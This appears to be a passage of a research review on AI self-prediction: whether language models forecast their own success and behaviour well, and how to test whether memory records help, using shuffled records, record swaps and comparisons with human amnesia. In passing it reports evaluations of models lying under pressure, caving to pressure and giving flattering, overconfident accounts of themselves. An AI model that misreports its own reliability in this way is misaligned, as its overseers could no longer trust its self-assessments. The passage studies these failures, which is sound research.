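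Babu, Yamshchikov and Shpilman (2026) reached a compatible result in *The Quine Test*. They had ten models write descriptions of themselves, put each description in another model's prompt, and had that model make 110 choices, such as between a memorable rounded figure and the exact one. On their scale, 1 means identical patterns of choice. A fresh copy of the model that wrote the description scored 0.979, and unrelated models scored about 0.89 with no description. Adding the self-descriptions did not raise scores on average.

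The receiving models could follow a useful description. When Babu and colleagues gave an author model an explicit set of preferences, its self-description transferred them almost as well as the original instructions did. A list of the author model's answers to the same 110 questions raised the score to between 0.955 and 0.960, but this only shows that models can copy an answer key. Lists of its answers to other questions did not help on average. This suggests that a raw record may not generalise, although most of those lists drew on questions where models' choices depended on the order of the options. Babu and colleagues also note that a description may be accurate and still fail to guide another model.

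### The flattering "you"

Asking models about "you" changes their answers, mainly by making them more favourable. On the six evaluations where a high rate means bad behaviour, Blandfort and Pawar found that forecasts about "you" were on average 15 percentage points lower than forecasts about AI agents in general (interval 11 to 19). The difference was 9 points when the models could see the exact items. For exam accuracy, where a high rate is good, forecasts about "you" were higher. Blandfort and Pawar added this analysis after seeing the test results, so it is weaker evidence than their planned comparisons.

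A lower forecast can be more accurate. For choosing answers by their points, the forecasts about "you" were on average 2 points too low, while those about AI agents in general were 31 points too high. For lying under pressure, both were too low, and the "you" forecasts were further off.

The wording of the question may explain part of the difference. In a check on the smaller models, 72 per cent of individual answers were exactly zero when the question was about "you", compared with 49 per cent when the same question was about AI agents in general. Asking "Would you do this?" tends to produce a statement of policy ("I would not"), while asking about AI agents in general produces an estimate of frequency.

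This can mislead memory research. A page of the assistant's failures could make it drop the flattering answer and instead give roughly the estimate for AI systems that it already had from training. Its calibration would improve by several points, but a page of another system's failures could have had the same effect. Correlation and AUROC are less affected by such a shift.

### Do larger models know themselves better?

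Blandfort and Pawar compared six smaller models with Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, using measurements from June to August 2026. They used only the four evaluations without long interactions, because some of the larger models hardly ever misbehaved on the others. The larger models' direct self-reports scored 0.02 higher than the smaller models' (interval −0.12 to +0.17).

That result doesn't show an improvement, but the interval is too wide to rule one out. A true gain of 0.17 would be larger than the difference between asking about "you" and asking about AI agents in general from a description. Blandfort and Pawar had hoped to rule out any advantage above 0.05 but report that they could not. Across all twelve entries, models with higher exam scores tended to give better self-reports (a correlation of 0.48), but with so few models this could easily be chance.

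Their other comparisons show little sign of growing self-knowledge. When shown the exact items, the larger models scored 0.36 and the smaller ones 0.32. The larger models' forecasts matched the smaller models' behaviour about as well as their own. Turning on reasoning improved self-prediction from the items for two of the three, but for those two it improved forecasts about AI agents in general even more. Better models seem to be better at predicting how an AI system would respond to a given question.

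### A generic prediction beside every self-prediction

So when a model predicts how often it does something without a record of its behaviour, it relies mostly on what it learned in training about AI assistants in general, and it shifts the estimate in a flattering direction when the question says "you". These predictions can still be fairly accurate. But a memory experiment that compares self-predictions with and without the record will overestimate how much the model learned from the record whenever the "you" prediction made without it is less accurate than the model's existing knowledge would allow.

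The twenty ambiguous invoices show how large the error could be. The record moved the assistant's forecast from 20 to 75 per cent, against an actual rate of 70, so the forecast went from being off by 50 points to being off by 5. Now suppose the researchers also ask, without the record, how often a capable AI agent would read the day first, and the assistant's forecast is 50 per cent. This generic prediction, about AI systems in general, is off by 20 points. The record has then improved on what the model could already predict by 15 points instead of 45.

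The researchers should ask the generic question again with the record in view. If that forecast also jumps to 75 per cent, the assistant has treated its own history as evidence about AI systems or about these invoices. It might be right to do so, but the researchers can only find out by measuring how other models behave on the same invoices. If those models also read the day first about 14 times in 20, the assistant has learned something true from the record that isn't specific to itself. If they do so only 4 times in 20, it has mistaken its own habit for a general one.

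Other models should answer the generic question along with the assistant. A model's own processing can influence its forecasts about others, so the assistant's generic prediction may contain some self-simulation, which would make the comparison too strict. Scoring generic predictions from several other models, both individually and averaged, would show how much difference that makes.

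## Do models' forecasts of their own success improve with experience?

Some models lower their forecasts of success after seeing how their earlier attempts turned out. Most models start out overconfident, so the lower forecasts are usually closer to the truth. There is much less evidence that seeing earlier results helps a model tell which tasks it will fail.

### Nine contracts

In the most direct test, Barkan and colleagues cast each model as a software contractor and offered it nine contracts in a row, each for one short Python task. The model stated its chance of success and accepted or declined in the same reply. If it accepted, it earned a dollar for a correct submission and lost a dollar for an incorrect one. All earlier offers, decisions, submissions and results stayed in the context window.

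To give every model an even chance of being able to solve any given task, the researchers drew on 271 tasks that all the tested models had solved and 193 that all of them had failed. Nine contracts that are each either solvable or unsolvable can form 2⁹, or 512, different sequences, and each model worked through every sequence once. After any run of solvable and unsolvable contracts, the next one is therefore solvable in exactly half the trials. A model can learn from its results that many of these contracts are beyond it, but it can learn which ones only from features of the tasks.

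Claude Sonnet 3.5 cut its acceptance rate to about half by the fifth contract, and its profits rose. Its average forecast fell only somewhat, and its AUROC did not improve. GPT 4.1 barely changed its forecasts or its decisions and roughly broke even throughout. By the ninth contract, the Claude Sonnet models and GPT 4.5 were earning much more than at the start, but their AUROC had improved only slightly. Claude Opus 4 did worse than any of the Sonnets, and several smaller models became worse at telling solvable tasks from unsolvable ones. At the ninth contract, every model's average forecast was still above 50 per cent.

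### Earning more without knowing more

A contract earns a dollar if it succeeds and loses a dollar if it fails, so a contractor who cared only about average profit would accept any contract with more than a 50 per cent chance of success. Barkan and colleagues inferred from the decisions that all the models were more cautious than this, and that each kept fairly consistently to a threshold, which could shift with its running profit. The instructions encouraged caution by telling the model to decline contracts it was not confident about and to take past failures as a sign of overconfidence.

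When the threshold is high, a modest drop in every forecast can change many decisions. Suppose a model accepts any contract for which it forecasts at least a 70 per cent chance of success, and it is offered ten contracts, of which it can solve five.

| | Forecasts on the five it can solve | Forecasts on the five it can't | Accepted | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 95, 95, 90, 90, 80 | 95, 85, 80, 75, 75 | 10 | $0 |
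| All lowered by 15 | 80, 80, 75, 75, 65 | 80, 70, 65, 60, 60 | 6 | $2 |

The model now makes money, although its average forecast is still 21 points too high and its AUROC is 0.78 in both rows. It could already rank the contracts fairly well, and the lower forecasts let it act on that ranking. A model that declined contracts at random would break even, so the profits in the experiment show some discrimination, most of which the model had before the first result came in.

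A model needs to know very little to lower its forecasts. Every model in this experiment fails about half the time, and a model that had learned only that would give every contract the same forecast.

It is also unclear whether the models should have lowered their forecasts all the way to 50 per cent. Under the Bayesian rule for updating a success rate, a prior of 85 per cent with the weight of ten attempts would fall to 12.5/18, or 69 per cent, after four successes and four failures. The models also saw results only for contracts they had accepted. In the second row of the table, the model succeeds on four of the six contracts it takes, so averaging its own results would give 67 per cent. Similarly, an office assistant that turns down the spreadsheets it expects to get wrong will see a higher success rate than if it attempted them all.

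The choice of tasks is a more serious problem for the question of self-knowledge. Every model could solve the solvable tasks and none could solve the others, so all the models would have had the same results on the same contracts. (For GPT 5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out later, the researchers replaced the tasks that broke this pattern.) Even the small gains in AUROC may mean only that models learned which Python tasks are hard for language models. The design suits a study of decisions under risk, which was its purpose, but it removes the differences between models that a test of self-knowledge needs.

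### Experience without results

A model may also learn something from doing a task before anyone marks its work. *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* (Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a sketch-guessing game. 164 people played it, and in mid-2024 two chatbots played it 30 times each. Players practised on five sketches with feedback, predicted how many of the next 20 they would get right, guessed those 20 without feedback, and then estimated their score.

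| | Correct out of 20 | Predicted before | Estimated after |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 12.38 | 13.10 | 12.87 |
| ChatGPT-4 | 12.50 | 13.23 | 16.07 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.93 | 10.03 | 14.40 |

Gemini got almost every sketch wrong, and its confidence rose afterward. At that rate, it had probably also missed most or all of the practice sketches, which came with the right answers, yet it still forecast that it would get half of the rest right. ChatGPT's forecast was about as accurate as people's on average, but its later estimate was much worse. People's estimates improved, with the typical error falling from 2.95 sketches to 2.36.

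In Cash and colleagues' next study, a 22-question trivia game played in early 2025, people's estimates of their own scores were no more accurate after the game than before it. Claude Sonnet 3.5's average error fell from 2.15 questions to 1.44, and Claude Haiku 3.5's fell from 2.50 to 2.07. These results make it hard to accept, as a general rule, the researchers' suggestion that people can learn about their own performance in a way these models can't.

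Long software tasks give an agent more evidence on which to base its forecasts, such as error messages and the output of its own tests. Barkan and colleagues had ten models work on 499 real software issues with up to 70 tool calls each, and asked for a new forecast after every call. Every Claude Sonnet model grew more overconfident on average as it worked, and only GPT-4o became much less overconfident, though the researchers had expected forecasts to improve. The Sonnet models quickly gained confidence on the issues they went on to fix, which at first raised their AUROC. Their confidence then gradually rose on the issues they would fail to fix as well, and the gain in AUROC disappeared. For four of the ten models, forecasts made after finishing separated successes from failures significantly better than the first forecasts had.

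Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, found the opposite trend on 100 harder software tasks. Claude Opus 4.5's average forecast of success fell from 58 per cent a quarter of the way through the work to 17 per cent at three quarters. The actual success rate was 27 per cent, so the forecasts went from too high to too low. Their AUROC also fell, from 0.62 to 0.52. GPT-5.2-Codex's forecasts fell too, by about the same amount on tasks that succeeded and tasks that failed. A second agent running on the same model made the forecasts and was told to look for signs of confusion, which may be why they fell here but rose in the other study.

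Their check for whether a lower forecast contains new information would be useful in memory experiments. They compared ordinary reviews of finished code with reviews in which the model had to look for bugs first. Looking for bugs lowered GPT-5.2-Codex's forecasts about equally on code that worked (11 points) and code that didn't (12 points), so it added pessimism but no information. Gemini 3 Pro's forecasts fell by 5 points on working code and 18 on failing code, and Claude Opus 4.5's fell by 8 and 16. Those gaps suggest real information, though with 100 tasks they could be chance. If a model learns from a record which jobs it will fail, its forecasts for those jobs should likewise fall further than its forecasts for the rest.

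Papers from later in 2026 report much the same difficulty. On long web-research tasks, *Last Step Matters* (2026) found that confidence averaged 77 per cent at the halfway point, but only 31 per cent of attempts succeeded. Confidence distinguished successes from failures well only near the end. *EmbodiedMonitor* (2026) tested eight models on tasks that involve acting in real or simulated physical settings. The models kept the same forecast from one report to the next 87.5 per cent of the time, and about nine in ten of those unchanged forecasts were of complete success. When models changed a forecast, it usually became more accurate. But a model's confidence rose after it reported progress even if the report was false, though by less than after a true one. A record that the model writes for itself could carry errors like these into later forecasts.

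### Fifty questions and an unreliable user

In deployment, the feedback in a record often comes from users, who may be wrong or say nothing. *LADDER* (Yin, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, with this kind of feedback. In each session, a model tried 50 multiple-choice questions from 20 exam subjects, and a simulated user reacted to its answers. The user knew three of the subjects well and might accept wrong answers in the others. The model then read through the questions and reactions and estimated its accuracy in each subject. It also made these estimates without any history.

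Fifteen of the 18 models made more accurate estimates without the history. GPT-5.5 was off by an average of 14 points per subject without it and 16 points with it. An inability to summarise a record doesn't explain the larger error, because GPT-5.5's average error was about 1 point when Yin and colleagues gave it correct marks for 398 answers. The error was nearly 29 points when 30 per cent of the marks were wrong.

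A good score here depends mostly on getting the overall success rate right. Yin and colleagues also tried simple formulas on the users' reactions, and for 14 of the 18 models the best formula gave every subject the same average. With GPT-5.5, that formula was off by 20 points, while separate counts for each subject were off by 39. The separate counts had very little data because each session included only two or three questions per subject, and many reactions contained no clear verdict.

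A correct summary of past answers may still be a poor forecast. In a further test, Yin and colleagues used a model's results on four questions in each subject to predict its results on the next four. Separate success rates for each subject predicted better than a single overall rate in two of six set-ups. This is weak evidence that the differences between subjects don't last, because four questions give an imprecise measure of accuracy. If a model's true accuracy in a subject is 90 per cent, the standard error is 15 percentage points.

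### Storing past judgements

Some newer systems keep a record of the model's earlier judgements as well as its results. *Critic Experience Bank* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds such a record to a critic, a component that estimates whether an agent's next click or command will advance its task. The critic and the agent run on the same model. After each task, the model reviews the whole attempt five times and labels each step productive or unproductive by majority vote. The bank stores the task, the situation, the action, what happened next, the label, and the confidence the critic stated beforehand. Before judging a new action, the critic receives the most similar past cases, two productive and two unproductive.

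Zeng and colleagues tested this with three models on web, phone and command-line tasks. In all twelve combinations, the critic did at least as well as six other methods that need no training, on both calibration and AUROC. They then removed or altered parts of the memory, using GPT-5.4 on a set of recorded website tasks.

| What the critic sees | Expected calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
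| No bank | 0.318 | 0.672 |
| Random cases from the bank | 0.218 | 0.682 |
| Similar cases, productive only | 0.241 | 0.671 |
| Similar cases, both kinds | 0.176 | 0.704 |

The critic judged the same actions in every row, so the memory can't have changed the behaviour the critic was predicting. Random cases produced 70 per cent of the improvement in calibration but only about 30 per cent of the improvement in AUROC. Only about 19 per cent of steps on these tasks counted as correct, so almost anything that made the critic less confident would have improved its calibration. Relevant cases do seem to make it slightly better at telling good actions from bad ones. Zeng and colleagues note that they did not separate the effect of a longer prompt. The random cases come close to a placebo record, but they still contain real results from this agent.

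Another test removed the critic's earlier confidence from the stored cases. The Brier score rose from 0.206 to 0.223, compared with 0.332 for a critic with no stored cases. So most of the benefit remained without the one item that describes the critic's own judgement. The rest of each case describes what happened when the agent tried an action on a particular page, which might be just as useful to another model.

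*PraMem* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) stores notes that sound more like self-knowledge, although the system predicts people's behaviour and not its own. It forecasts what someone will do next on a video and shopping platform, such as whether they will buy a product. It first practises on the person's past actions, then uses its mistakes to write notes about the person's habits and warnings about the model's own tendencies, such as giving too much weight to the most recent actions.

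The open model GPT-OSS-120B reached 84.7 per cent accuracy with these notes and 73.5 per cent when it saw only the person's recent actions. Performance fell when Li and colleagues removed either kind of note, so the warnings do contribute. But the warnings may not be specific to this model. The list starts with general cautions about language models, before any practice. GPT-OSS-120B's notes also raised the accuracy of a different model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, by about the same amount, from 63.8 to 75.6 per cent. Li and colleagues suggest that the two models share biases. However, the test transferred both kinds of notes together, so the notes about the person could account for much of the gain.

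### Where the newest models start

No one has repeated the contract experiment on the leading models of late 2026, but some of these models have made forecasts without a record. *AgentTime* (2026) asked three of them how long they would take on each of 222 tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 all had a median forecast of 15 minutes, but their actual medians were 6, 10 and 13 minutes, respectively. The identical median forecasts suggest a shared belief about how long such tasks take more than knowledge of their own speeds, though they are only weak evidence.

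*rTaste* (2026) had research agents forecast the outcomes of experiments they had designed. GPT-6 Astra and three other models gave probabilities that were too high on average, while those from Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5 were too low. A separate model that saw only the original research paper and the agents' written plans forecast about as well as the agents did (a Brier score difference of 0.006, with an interval that includes zero). The agents' extra reading and searching therefore gave them no measurable advantage, though they were forecasting experimental outcomes and not strictly their own ability.

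An underconfident model would be a good subject for a memory experiment. If its record contained mostly failures, lowering its confidence on every task would make its calibration worse, so an improvement would have to come from something more specific, such as learning which tasks it can do.

### Whose failures?

General caution, or facts about the tasks that hold for every model, could still explain the better forecasts of success. None of the experiments that gave models a history of results tested this by substituting another model's history and comparing the forecasts. Blandfort and Pawar did make such a swap, but for rates of behaviour such as caving to pressure. The studies also collected no generic predictions to compare with the models' forecasts about themselves.

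## What must a memory-removal control take away?

Researchers usually test an agent's memory by switching it off. A survey, *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), gives the example of Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft and reached milestones 15.3 times more slowly without its library of saved skills. Such a comparison shows that an agent depends on its memory, but not which part it depends on. *What to Admit and How to Present* (2026) acknowledges this limit in its own no-memory test. Removing all memories stopped conflicting ones from misleading the model, but the model also lost nearly all its ability to follow users' preferences.

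A full record makes the spreadsheet assistant's prompt longer, gives examples of how results are formatted, describes the kinds of job to expect, and shows how often the assistant succeeds on average. Any of these could improve the assistant's forecasts even if it never learned which jobs it gets wrong.

### Placebo records

Researchers can separate these effects by comparing the true record with a series of placebo records, each lacking one more thing than the one before it.

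| What the assistant sees | What is missing, compared with the row above |
|---|---|
| True record | |
| Same jobs, outcomes shuffled among them | Which jobs succeeded |
| Same jobs, outcomes redrawn at another model's average rate | The assistant's own average success rate |
| Same jobs, no outcomes | Examples of outcomes |
| Unrelated text of equal length | The jobs |
| No record | Length |

Suppose the record lists 40 jobs, of which 16 succeeded. The shuffled version assigns the same 16 successes to jobs at random. If another model succeeds on 70 per cent of such jobs, the redrawn version has 28 successes, also placed at random. The version without outcomes replaces each result with a neutral line of the same length.

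Withholding official results can still leave an agent with information about outcomes. In *Review the Episodes, Refine the Lessons* (2026), an agent running on GPT-6 Astra practised eight tasks, such as collecting coffee beans, for 20 episodes each and kept notes. In one version, the researchers withheld the official results and also left step counts out of its record. Over the last five episodes, the agent's mean score was 71.2 with only a general memory of the task, 90.0 with notes written without official results, and 98.0 with notes written with them. About 70 per cent of the gain therefore came without the official results. The study measured task performance, not forecasting, and the agent could presumably see when something had gone wrong. The assistant could likewise see this in its full transcripts, which contain error messages and abandoned attempts. Short entries that give only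 the job and its result are much easier to blank or shuffle.

Researchers also have to decide which records to shuffle together. *MetaShare* (2026), which describes agents that learn from shared records of failure, shuffles explanations only among unsuccessful attempts. The number of entries and their format stay the same, so a drop in performance suggests that the system was using the link between an approach and its result. Shuffling the assistant's outcomes only among invoice jobs would preserve its success rate on invoices but hide which invoice jobs went well. Shuffling outcomes across all jobs would hide both.

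Shuffling the results doesn't change the assistant's original record of eleven failures, since every job gets the same result back. *In-Context Fixation* (2026) also reports that when every example in the prompt had the same label, the accuracy of six small models fell to 12 per cent or less, because they drew their answers from the labels they had just seen. An assistant that forecasts failure after eleven failures could likewise be repeating the results in its record, so the record needs a mix of outcomes.

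### A worked example

The figures below are invented. The error is the average gap between the assistant's forecast success rate and its measured rate, across many kinds of job.

| Record | Prediction error | Improvement on the row above |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | |
| Filler | 0.29 | 0.01 |
| Shuffled outcomes | 0.22 | 0.07 |
| True record | 0.15 | 0.07 |

The filler condition shows that prompt length explains only 0.01 of the total improvement of 0.15. The shuffled record adds another 0.07 by supplying the right jobs, the format and the assistant's average success rate. The remaining 0.07 depends on matching each job with its own result. For this kind of comparison, *Ground-Truth Labels Matter* (2022) proposes dividing the advantage of correct labels over random ones by their advantage over no examples. Here that ratio is 0.07/0.15, or 0.47.

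Shuffling the outcomes keeps the assistant's average success rate, which is a fact about this model, so the improvement from shuffled outcomes shouldn't be dismissed as a placebo effect. The redrawn outcomes help to show how much knowing that rate reduces the error. If they gave an error of 0.27, then 0.05 of the improvement would come from having the assistant's own rate instead of the other model's, and 0.02 from the jobs and the format. This comparison only works if the two models' rates differ. If they differ a lot, the redrawn record may mislead the assistant and produce a larger error than a record with no outcomes, which is a good reason to run both.

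Shuffled outcomes can mislead too. Suppose the record has ten jobs of each of two kinds, with eight successes among the 20. After a random shuffle, the apparent success rate for each kind has a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points around the overall 40 per cent. An assistant that treats those differences as real will make worse forecasts than one that knows only the overall rate, which makes the true record look more useful than it is. One remedy is to add a version that lists the jobs without outcomes and states the total ("8 of 20 succeeded"). If the error with that version were 0.19, the estimated benefit of knowing which jobs succeeded would be 0.04 instead of 0.07.

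Some of these differences may be noise. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) tested the memory of robot-control systems by swapping stored memories between trials. Swapping in a memory of a different fact changed 14.2 per cent of outcomes, but swapping in a memory of the same fact changed 13.1 per cent, and altering a number by the smallest possible amount changed 11.9 per cent. The first figure alone therefore doesn't show that the system was using the fact. A self-prediction experiment could include a similar check by rewording the true record without changing its content. If that moved the error by 0.02, the 0.01 change from filler would not be evidence of an effect.

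Even a reliable gap between true and shuffled outcomes may arise because some jobs are hard for every model. Researchers can check for this by substituting another model's record.

### What random labels showed

Shuffled outcomes have a precedent in research on in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) gave six language models 16 labelled examples of tasks such as judging the sentiment of a sentence, then replaced the correct labels with random ones. They tested each model with two methods. Performance generally fell by no more than 5 percentage points, and models still did better with randomly labelled examples than with none.

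Other features of the examples often mattered more. Using sentences from an unrelated source lowered performance by 3 to 16 points in most set-ups. Replacing the labels with random English words lowered it by 5 to 16 points when models predicted the label directly. If the examples no longer paired inputs with labels, they helped little or not at all. Min and colleagues also found that random labels did even less harm when they occurred with the same frequencies as the true ones. A shuffled record preserves those frequencies exactly, so it may be a surprisingly good substitute for the real record.

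One explanation is that the examples remind a model of a task it already knows. *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* (2023) calls this task recognition and distinguishes it from task learning, in which the model learns a new link between inputs and labels. A record could also work through task recognition. Entries about messy invoices might prompt the assistant to apply what it learned in training about AI systems and spreadsheets. It would then forecast failure regardless of the outcomes listed in the record.

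Later experiments found that labels matter more than those averages suggest. *Ground-Truth Labels Matter* reports that the accuracy of the model GPT-J on a hate-speech dataset differed by as much as 80 points between correct and entirely wrong labels. The effect varied widely between tasks and was weakest where the model could hardly do the task at all. Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, found that random labels usually worsened the probabilities that models gave to each label, even where accuracy barely changed. The damage grew with more examples, and their largest model did worse with random labels on every task.

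They also asked the models to tell which of two researchers on the team had written a private message, a task no model could have met in training. All but one of the models did better than chance, so those models must have learned the link between message and writer from the examples. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) traces how this can happen in three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. When the labels are arbitrary, some components match the new input to earlier examples of the same class, then copy the label. An assistant could use its record in much the same way, by finding similar past jobs and copying their results.

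These findings make a small gap between shuffled and true outcomes hard to interpret. The assistant may be unable to use the record, or its training may already have taught it which jobs tend to fail. Random labels reduce performance only slightly when a model already knows the answers, but they should reduce it much more when the answers are specific to one model, as they were with the private messages.

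An average is also more useful for forecasting than for labelling sentences. Knowing that 40 per cent of reviews are positive does little to help a model classify the next one, but knowing that it succeeds on 40 per cent of jobs may give the assistant most of what it needs for a good forecast. The *LADDER* experiments also suggested this. Researchers should therefore expect shuffled records to do well on calibration, and look for the benefit of true outcomes mainly in discrimination. They should also score the forecasts as probabilities and use more than 16 past jobs, since Kossen and colleagues found that yes-or-no accuracy and short prompts can both hide the effect of labels.

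Most of this work used models that are now old and small. The leading models of late 2026 may make better use of true outcomes, since larger models reacted more strongly to labels, but this isn't safe to assume. *Imitation Dominates Reinforcement* (2026) gave agents records of past attempts with the middle steps shuffled, so that the plan no longer made sense, and the agents performed about as well as with the original records.

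Researchers also disagree about whether examples can override what a model learned in training. *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023) found that large models followed flipped labels, such as "negative" for positive reviews, while small ones ignored them. Kossen and colleagues found that small models responded to flipped labels too, but that even large models remained less certain than with normal labels, and that adding examples eventually stopped narrowing the gap. If a model's predictions about itself behave the same way, an assistant that overrates itself might stay too optimistic however many failures it reads about.

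### Adding and removing sessions in steps

Researchers can also vary the amount of experience by giving the assistant records of 0, 5, 10, 20 and 40 past jobs, with filler to keep the length constant, and checking whether its forecasts improve as the number of jobs rises. If the assistant's prior forecast is 80 per cent, with the weight of ten attempts, and its true success rate is 20 per cent, the Bayesian rule for updating a success rate would lower the forecast to 60, 50, 40 and 32 per cent after 5, 10, 20 and 40 typical results. If a few failures simply made the assistant more cautious, its forecast would probably drop early and then level off.

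A rising curve could still come from learning about the tasks, so the researchers should also run the shuffled record at every size. If the assistant is learning which jobs it fails, the advantage of the true record over the shuffled one should grow as the record gains results for each kind of job. They should also vary which sessions they include and in what order. When Kossen and colleagues gave models equal numbers of normal and flipped examples, the models favoured whichever kind came last.

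Removing sessions should undo the improvement if the researchers also remove everything derived from them. If the assistant has condensed 40 sessions into a page of advice, deleting 20 transcripts leaves the advice intact. The assistant has to rewrite the page from the remaining sessions, preferably several times, because the result can vary. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that the same experiences produced quite different notes depending on how the model grouped its updates.

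Their results also show why accuracy might not rise with experience even when the experience is useful. On a simulated shopping site, performance fell from 0.64 with notes based on 8 examples to 0.20 with notes based on 128, the same as with no memory. Performance with the raw logs did not drop in this way. On a set of visual puzzles, agents that managed their own memory improved at first and then got worse. GPT-5.5 scored 78 per cent without memory, peaked at 80 with it, and fell to 68 after 400 steps. Researchers who stored only notes might wrongly conclude that the later sessions contained nothing useful, so an experiment should include raw episodes for comparison.

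Raw records can become too long as well. Hu, Lian and colleagues (2025) found in *Unveiling the Learning Mind of Language Models* that performance on maths problems dropped sharply once the prompt contained more than 900 examples. Small models may struggle with much less. With records of up to three earlier games, a model with 1.5 billion parameters won 11 per cent of its checkers games, compared with 30 per cent without the records. For a 32-billion-parameter version playing the board game Stratego, records raised the win rate from 60 to 80 per cent. Each figure comes from only 20 matches, but the contrast suggests that a flat or falling curve may reflect a model's ability to read its record more than the record's contents.

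### When removal makes no difference

The assistant may have learned from those sessions even if its forecasts remain just as accurate after the researchers delete every transcript. Studies of people with amnesia show how this is possible.

A patient known as K.C. lost all memory of the events of his life after a motorcycle accident. Klein, Loftus and Kihlstrom describe in *Self-Knowledge of an Amnesic Patient* (1996) how the psychologist Endel Tulving twice asked him to rate how well a list of traits described him. His two sets of ratings agreed with each other 78 per cent of the time and with his mother's ratings of him 73 per cent of the time. The accident had also changed his personality. *Memory as Social Glue* describes him as thrill-seeking and extroverted before it and rather reserved afterwards. Juskenaite, Quinette and colleagues report in *Preserved Self-Evaluation in Amnesia Supports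 Access to the Self through Introspective Computation* (2016) that his ratings matched his mother's view of his new personality and not his old one. He had apparently learned what he was now like without being able to remember anything he had done.

Klein and colleagues studied a temporary memory loss, which is closer to a removal experiment. W.J., an 18-year-old student, could not recall a single event from her first term at college after a head injury. She rated how well 80 traits described her during that term, and did so again four weeks later, after her memory had returned. The two sets of ratings were consistent. Klein, Rozendal and Cosmides (2002) concede in *A Social–Cognitive Neuroscience Analysis of the Self* that she might have relied on older memories she still had. They also point out that such cases show only that people can judge their traits without remembering episodes, and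 don't show what people use instead.

Self-knowledge may survive the loss of the memories behind it as a stored summary ("I am sociable"). Juskenaite and colleagues suggest that people could also know what they are like by imagining a situation and noticing how they are inclined to act. This resembles self-simulation in language models and needs no stored knowledge of past behaviour.

Self-knowledge does not always survive amnesia so well, because a person's summary of themselves can outlast the evidence for it and go out of date. *Who Are You?*, a study of seven patients who had difficulty forming new memories, found that the patients' self-ratings stayed stable for a year but differed from their caregivers' ratings. The differences shrank when the caregivers rated the patients as they used to be, which suggests that the patients may have been describing their past selves.

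If the assistant has a saved note that it often misreads dates, it could keep forecasting accurately after losing every transcript, much as K.C. could describe himself. The note still came from experience. Researchers can test for this by deleting only the transcripts, only the notes, and then both. If the forecasts stay accurate after either deletion alone but not after both, the assistant learned from its sessions, and both the transcripts and the notes contained what it learned.

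Deleting both removes memory more completely than is possible in any study of amnesia, because the assistant's weights are fixed and it then keeps nothing from its past sessions. If its forecasts are just as accurate after the deletion, the record was not improving them, though it may have contained useful information that the assistant failed to apply.

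## What does swapping records between models show?

Shuffling the outcomes in the spreadsheet assistant's record can show that its forecasts depend on which jobs succeeded, but those jobs may be easy or hard for every model. To find out whether the assistant has learned about itself, researchers can bring in a second model with its own record and make two different swaps. In a record swap, the assistant still predicts its own behaviour but reads the other model's record. If its forecasts get worse, the content of its own record mattered. In a reader swap, the other model reads the assistant's record and predicts the assistant's behaviour. If it does as well as the assistant, the assistant has shown no privileged access. The two swaps are easy to confuse because in both, a model reads another model's record.

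### Both swaps in one table

The scores below are invented. Each score is the correlation between forecast and measured success rates across many kinds of job. The second model is called Model B.

| Reader | Record | Predicting the assistant | Predicting Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | None | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Assistant | Assistant's | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Assistant | Model B's | 0.25 | 0.55 |
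| Model B | None | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Model B | Assistant's | 0.55 | 0.35 |
| Model B | Model B's | 0.30 | 0.60 |

The record swap applies only to the assistant's predictions about itself. These predictions score 0.50 when the assistant has its own record and 0.25 when it has Model B's, so most of the benefit depends on whose record it is. The score with Model B's record is still 0.05 higher than with no record, perhaps because both records show which jobs are hard for any model.

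Researchers also need the assistant's score without a record, because a wrong record can lower the score. If swapping in Model B's record lowered the assistant's score from 0.50 to 0.10, the drop would be 0.40, even though the assistant's own record had added only 0.30. The two records should also have the same heading, such as "your past jobs". An assistant that knows a record is another model's may ignore it, and the researchers would then be measuring the effect of the label.

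The reader swap changes only which model reads the record. The assistant scores 0.50 when it predicts itself from its own record, and Model B scores 0.55 when it predicts the assistant from the same record. The assistant gains a good deal from its record, but another model can gain as much.

### Why one outsider isn't enough

Model B scores 0.05 higher than the assistant in every comparison, including those without a record, so it is the better forecaster. This difference in skill could hide a small private advantage for the assistant. Suppose the assistant knew something about itself that the record left out, and this raised its score from 0.50 to 0.55. The reader swap would then produce a tie, and the researchers would wrongly conclude that the assistant had no privileged access.

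They can avoid this by having the same model predict itself from its own record and another model from that model's record. The assistant's skill as a reader is the same whether it predicts itself (0.50) or Model B (0.55). But Model B might be easier to predict, as it is in this table, so both models need to make both predictions. The two self-prediction scores (0.50 and 0.60) add up to 1.10, as do the two scores for predicting the other model from that model's record (0.55 and 0.55). Each model appears once as reader and once as subject in each total, so differences in skill and predictability cancel out when the totals are compared. With the private advantage, the self-prediction total would have been 1.15.

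Real differences in skill can be much larger than this. In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026) had five small models predict whether each of the five would answer questions correctly, without training them on past results. Llama3.1-8B predicted its own correctness with an AUROC of 0.717. Mistral-7B predicted Llama's correctness with an AUROC of 0.532, while Qwen3-8B reached 0.819. Llama would therefore seem to have privileged access if compared only with Mistral, but not if compared only with Qwen. Qwen3-8B was the best predictor of all five models, but it predicted its own correctness less well than that of any other model. The average AUROC was 0.685 when models predicted themselves and 0.694 when they predicted each other.

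### What Blandfort and Pawar swapped

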